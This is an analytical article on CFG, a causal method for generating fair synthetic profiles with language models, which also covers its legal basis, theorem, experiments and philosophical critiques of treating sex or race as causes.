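Suppose $3,000 of the indirect effect goes through education, either directly to salary or through employment, and the other $2,000 goes through employment alone. A user might want to remove the $2,000 but keep the $3,000, since graduates of either sex tend to earn more.

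American anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. *Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets the ban on disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects, and says the ban on disparate impact may cover all three kinds of effect. The law makes an exception for business necessity, so an employer can defend a rule with a disparate impact by showing, for instance, that the job requires a certain qualification.

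Plečko and Bareinboim apply the distinction to a simplified version of the Berkeley admissions dispute, in which men's admission rate is 14 percentage points higher than women's. Being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by 20 points, and applying to one raises the chance of admission by 70 points, which accounts for the whole gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). Sex has no direct effect on admission, so there is no disparate treatment. Whether there is disparate impact depends on whether the choice of department counts as a business necessity.

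In CFG, the user names a set of business-necessity variables, which play the same role as resolving variables. A path from sex to salary is exempt from removal if it passes through at least one of them. Naming education exempts two paths:

sex → education → salary

sex → education → employment → salary

It does not exempt the direct path or the path through employment alone. Removing these two effects, $4,000 and $2,000, leaves a gap of $4,000, of which $3,000 comes through education and $1,000 from age. The user decides separately whether to remove the age part as well, which would leave $3,000.

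In effect, each woman gets the employment and salary of a man of her age and education. The women's average rises to $56,000, while the men's stays at $60,000 because CFG takes one group as the reference, here men. With women as the reference, the gap in this example would also be $4,000, but the men's average would fall to $54,000. The parts of the gap add up so neatly only because the invented effects don't interact. If a degree raised men's pay more than women's, removing the direct effect would also change how much of the gap came through education.

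For some sets of exceptions, the permitted effects may not be computable from data. Okanović and colleagues give a sufficient condition for computing them, called backward closure. If the set of exceptions contains a variable, it must also contain every direct cause of that variable that sex influences. Education alone meets the condition, but employment alone doesn't, because sex influences education and education influences employment.

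This is because exempting only employment would keep education's influence on employment but remove its direct influence on salary. The calculation would then use a woman's real education to determine her employment and the education she would have had as a man to determine her pay. No dataset shows how these two levels of education are paired. CFG can still proceed by assuming that people keep their rank, though data on real people can't confirm this. For example, a woman with more education than 70% of comparable women is assumed to have had, as a man, more education than 70% of comparable men.

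### How the method writes a profile

CFG works in five steps:

1. A classifier checks whether the request raises a fairness concern. A language model then lists the variables in it and any values the user has supplied.
2. A statistical model estimates from survey data how these variables occur together in the real population.
3. CFG takes a causal graph from a library or has a language model propose one.
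4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which exceptions to make. An algorithm called fairadapt then adjusts the survey data, one variable at a time in causal order. To remove the direct effect of sex on salary, it takes a woman at the 70th percentile of pay among women of her age, education and employment, and gives her the 70th percentile for comparable men.
5. CFG draws a profile from the adjusted data and puts its values in the prompt. The language model writes a story around them, and CFG asks again if the story gets a value wrong.

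The language model therefore never determines the salary. CFG moves these decisions outside the model without correcting its associations, so the method also works on closed models.

The survey data are necessary because models often misrepresent the population. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compared ten open models with three American surveys. The models first generated only the final outcome for people from the survey, then the mediators too, and finally the whole profile. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects that disadvantaged the protected group in reality were larger in the model's output, and 7% to 44% had the opposite sign.

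Gemma 3 27B, for example, reversed the direct effect of race on marijuana use. In the survey, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely than white people to use marijuana monthly, after accounting for age, sex, education and income. When Gemma generated the education, income and marijuana use, Black and Hispanic people were 4.3 points more likely to use it. Qwen 3.5 27B reversed the direct effect of race on diabetes. Being Black or Hispanic directly raised the risk by 5.7 points in the survey but lowered it by 1.8 points in Qwen's output.

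### Guessing sex from salary

Users ordinarily supply causes and ask for their effects, but they can also supply an applicant's age, education, employment and salary and ask for the person's sex. None of these attributes influences sex, so there is no causal effect to remove from the answer. Salary still helps predict sex, because sex has influenced salary.

CFG deals with this by adjusting the whole population first and only then looking up the share of women among people who match the profile. Suppose half of all 40-year-olds are women, and 40% of the men but only 20% of the women earn more than $80,000. A 40-year-old who earns that much is a woman with probability

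0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3

After CFG removes all effects of sex, 40% of women earn that much, the same share as men. Salary therefore no longer helps predict sex, and a person who earns that much has a 1/2 probability of being a man. Using salary to predict sex doesn't assume that salary causes sex.

Requests that mix the two kinds are harder. Suppose a user supplies a woman's age and real education, asks for her employment and salary, and wants all effects of sex removed. Her education may already reflect her sex, so adding an adjusted salary would combine facts from two populations. Okanović and colleagues solve this by overwriting the education as well, so a user who asked for a woman without a degree could get a story about a graduate.

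### What the theorem guarantees

Okanović and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case in which CFG removes every effect of sex on the outputs. With men as the reference, every equation in the causal model then uses the value "man":

P(outputs | sex, age), adjusted = P(outputs | man, age), real

Once sex is fixed in every equation, the outputs depend only on age and noise. The graph has no hidden common cause of sex and the outputs, so among people of the same age the noise has the same distribution for both sexes. Men and women of the same age therefore get the same distribution of profiles, and for reversed requests the guessed sex depends only on age.

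The guarantee holds among profiles of the same age. If a user asks mainly for older men and younger women, salaries can still differ between the sexes. Sex is unrelated to the entire profile only if the user also chooses ages without regard to sex.

The theorem assumes that the graph is correct and that CFG has the population's exact distribution. It doesn't cover business-necessity exceptions or anything the language model adds to the story. One of the paper's examples, written after CFG removed all effects on salary, is about Martha, a part-time library assistant in her sixties or seventies who loves gardening and earns less than $25,000. The language model added the library and the gardening, and it had access to Martha's sex when it did, though a single story can't show a bias in the distribution.

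### Results on surveys and a synthetic population

The experiments used four models, from Qwen3-4B to Gemma 4-31B, and the same three surveys as Plečko's study. The surveys cover race, income and marijuana use; race, obesity and diabetes; and sex, type of employer and salary. A fourth population was synthetic, with known equations. In the main tests, the models generated complete profiles using CFG, and another language model read the stories and recorded the values in them.

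Before removing any causal effects, Okanović and colleagues checked whether the stories reproduced the real gaps. For Llama 3-8B, the average error in the gap for final outcomes was 0.63 percentage points with CFG and 4.14 with an ordinary prompt. The error rose to 12.42 when the prompt included the correct probabilities and Llama chose the values.

They then removed one kind of effect at a time, or all three at once. The table shows average effect sizes in percentage points, without business-necessity exceptions. Income is an example of an intermediate outcome, and marijuana use is an example of a final outcome.

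| Removed | Measured | Intermediate outcomes | Final outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Direct effect | 5.59 → 0.75 | 6.82 → 1.32 |
| Indirect effect | Indirect effect | 3.33 → 1.04 | 2.62 → 0.97 |
| Spurious effect | Spurious effect | 0.76 → 0.09 | 2.98 → 0.08 |
| All three | Total gap | 8.65 → 0.64 | 6.56 → 0.54 |

The chosen effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons. The other seven all came from the employment survey and started with effects of at most 0.76 points. Guessing sex from employment, education and age in the synthetic population also worked, and the total gap fell from 8.44 points to 0.97.

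The four models gave very similar results, but the design almost guarantees this. The values in the stories matched those in CFG's prompts at least 98.7% of the time, so the test mainly measures the statistical adjustment and the models' ability to copy. Drawing the profile of a real man of the requested age, whatever sex the user asked for, would be much simpler and should remove every effect equally well, because the theorem implies that it gives the same distribution. The more distinctive claim is that CFG can remove some paths and keep others.

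The evidence for that claim is weaker. Okanović and colleagues tested business-necessity exceptions only on the synthetic population, where women were 9.27 points more likely than men to earn less than $50,000. The direct effect added 6.65 points to this gap and the indirect effect added 6.96. The spurious effect reduced it by 4.34 because the women were older on average and pay rose with age, so removing that effect alone would widen the gap. The table shows the results with education exempt.

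| Removed | Measured | Before | After, complete profiles | After, guessing sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Direct effect | 6.65 | 2.25 | 1.22 |
| Indirect effect, except through education | Indirect effect | 6.96 | 7.26 | 6.33 |
| Spurious effect | Spurious effect | 4.34 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| All three, except through education | Total gap | 9.27 | 4.15 | 4.06 |

The direct effect isn't exempt and should have fallen to zero, but a third of it remained in complete profiles. The indirect effect should also have fallen, because in the population's equations women have less full-time work than men with the same education, but it rose slightly in complete profiles. Okanović and colleagues call this result consistent with the exemption, but acknowledge that their measure can't separate permitted effects from effects that CFG failed to remove. They could have used the known equations to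 compute how large the effects through education should be and compared that figure with the results. They ran each experiment with only one random seed, so the margins of error leave out variation between runs.

### Dependence on data and on the graph

CFG needs data that cover the right population and include every variable in the request. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that such data may be missing or unrepresentative. The method also treats the background variables as one block, so a user can't remove the influence of age while keeping that of region.

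Even with good data, people can disagree about the graph. Okanović and colleagues had five language models propose graphs for 12 cases, with the variables in five different orders. GPT-6 Astra matched the researchers' graph 85.0% of the time, Gemma 4-31B 60.0% and Llama 3-8B 11.7%. In the employment survey, Astra always placed type of employer before working hours, while the researchers placed hours first. Okanović and colleagues accept both orders as plausible, since people may choose an employer to suit the hours they can work, or work the hours their employer requires.

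If hours come before type of employer in the order, education and hours form a backward-closed set of exceptions. If type of employer comes first, they don't, so the user would have to exempt it too or rely on the assumption about ranks. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) warns more generally that slight errors in a causal model can significantly affect conclusions about fairness.

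Hidden common causes are a further problem. In Pearl's hiring example, family wealth can improve both education and pay, but none of the three survey graphs includes it. The problem is probably worse for race than for sex. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) treats biological sex as effectively randomised at birth, whereas race depends on ancestry and social circumstances. Black and white families differ in wealth, so an estimate of the direct effect of race on income may include some of the effect of family wealth.

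### Who decides which paths are justified

The user makes this choice in CFG, and it can change the result as much as the data do. In the applicant example, suppose women work fewer hours because they do more childcare. An employer may regard hours as a legitimate reason for lower pay and exempt both education and employment, which leaves a gap of $6,000. A women's organisation may exempt only education, which leaves $4,000, or exempt nothing, which leaves the $1,000 from age. The user can also, under the rules, exempt salary itself, in which case every path to salary counts as justified and the gap stays at $10,000.

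A CFG user only has to select business necessity, whereas an employer in court has to defend that claim against the other side's objections. Okanović and colleagues write that the choice requires expertise in the subject and consideration of the affected groups, but the method does not enforce this. More broadly, a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World questions the kind of reasoning about equality needed to sort paths into fair and unfair ones.

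As with word swaps and invariant reward models, removing an effect is a mistake when group membership is relevant. If a medical school used CFG to write training cases without any effect of race, students would not learn from them that diabetes risk differs by race.

### Whether sex or race can be a cause

CFG's graph assumes that sex could be changed while the rest of the causal system kept working as before. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that this makes sense. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) quotes the statistician Paul Holland's principle "no causation without manipulation", under which an attribute can never be a cause. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) recounts a thought experiment by Kilbertus about a pregnant woman whose job application is rejected. Asking whether she would have got the job as a man requires deciding whether this man was born male, whether the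 employer merely took her for a man, and whether he is still pregnant.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They argue that social categories violate modularity, the assumption in causal graphs that one causal mechanism can be changed without altering the others. In their analogy, a graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Mass and believing in the resurrection, but these are part of what being Catholic is. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and there would be no reason to expect it to have the same effects.

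They make the same argument about sex and the choice of department at Berkeley. They think the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so an arrow from sex to department divides a single social fact into a cause and an effect. They would replace causal graphs with diagrams of what makes up a category, and then debate which ways of acting on that category are wrong. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls the counterfactual model of discrimination "wrong". Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, conclude that social categories may often not allow the changes that counterfactual methods require.

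If the critics are right, the $4,000 direct effect in the applicant example has no clear meaning. It is supposed to be the effect of sex apart from education and employment, but the critics think sex as a social category consists partly of differences in things like education and employment.

Pearl replies that an intervention doesn't have to be physically possible. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives his example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can change it. This answers Holland but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who agree that practical difficulty doesn't matter. We know what it would mean for the moon's pull to be weaker, but they claim that we don't know what sex would be without the social facts that surround it.

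Other defenders change the target of the intervention. Greiner and Rubin propose the employer's perception of a person's race, which an experimenter can alter by changing a name. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, finds this helpful for the direct path but not for the path through qualifications, because the current employer's perception can't explain the education an applicant already has. Weinberger prefers to say that such experiments manipulate a signal of race. Both accounts suit tests that change the name on a résumé, but they are less useful for CFG, whose distinctive feature is that it can keep or remove the path through education. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also challenge the appeal to perception.

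In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue that race can be a cause even though it is socially constructed. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though changing the object from red to blue would also change its exact shade. It would be a mistake to put "red" and "crimson" in one graph as separate causes. Race similarly summarises more detailed facts, such as ancestry, appearance and social position, so changing someone's race means changing some of these. The modeller has to state which facts make up race, and others can then dispute the list.

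This defence creates a difficulty for CFG. Mossé and colleagues describe views on which a person's education, such as attending Howard University, can be part of what constitutes their race. CFG's survey graphs treat race and education as cause and effect, which is legitimate only if education is not part of what constitutes race.

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep a person's group fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for the person to get another result. If a company hires everyone from the majority but only qualified people from the minority, a rejected minority applicant would have needed better qualifications, while majority applicants are hired without them. This difference reveals the discrimination without having to establish what the applicant would have been like as a member of the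 other group. The approach measures unfairness in decisions and does not generate profiles.

CFG's output can also be described without supposing that anyone's sex changes. When CFG removes every effect, the theorem's formula uses only the real distribution among men of a given age. When it exempts education, CFG gives women the jobs and pay of real men with the same age and education. A critic can accept both calculations and still deny that the difference CFG removed was "the effect of sex". But a user who agrees with the critic needs another reason to keep the difference in education, because the original reason for treating it separately was that education is a distinct step between sex and pay.
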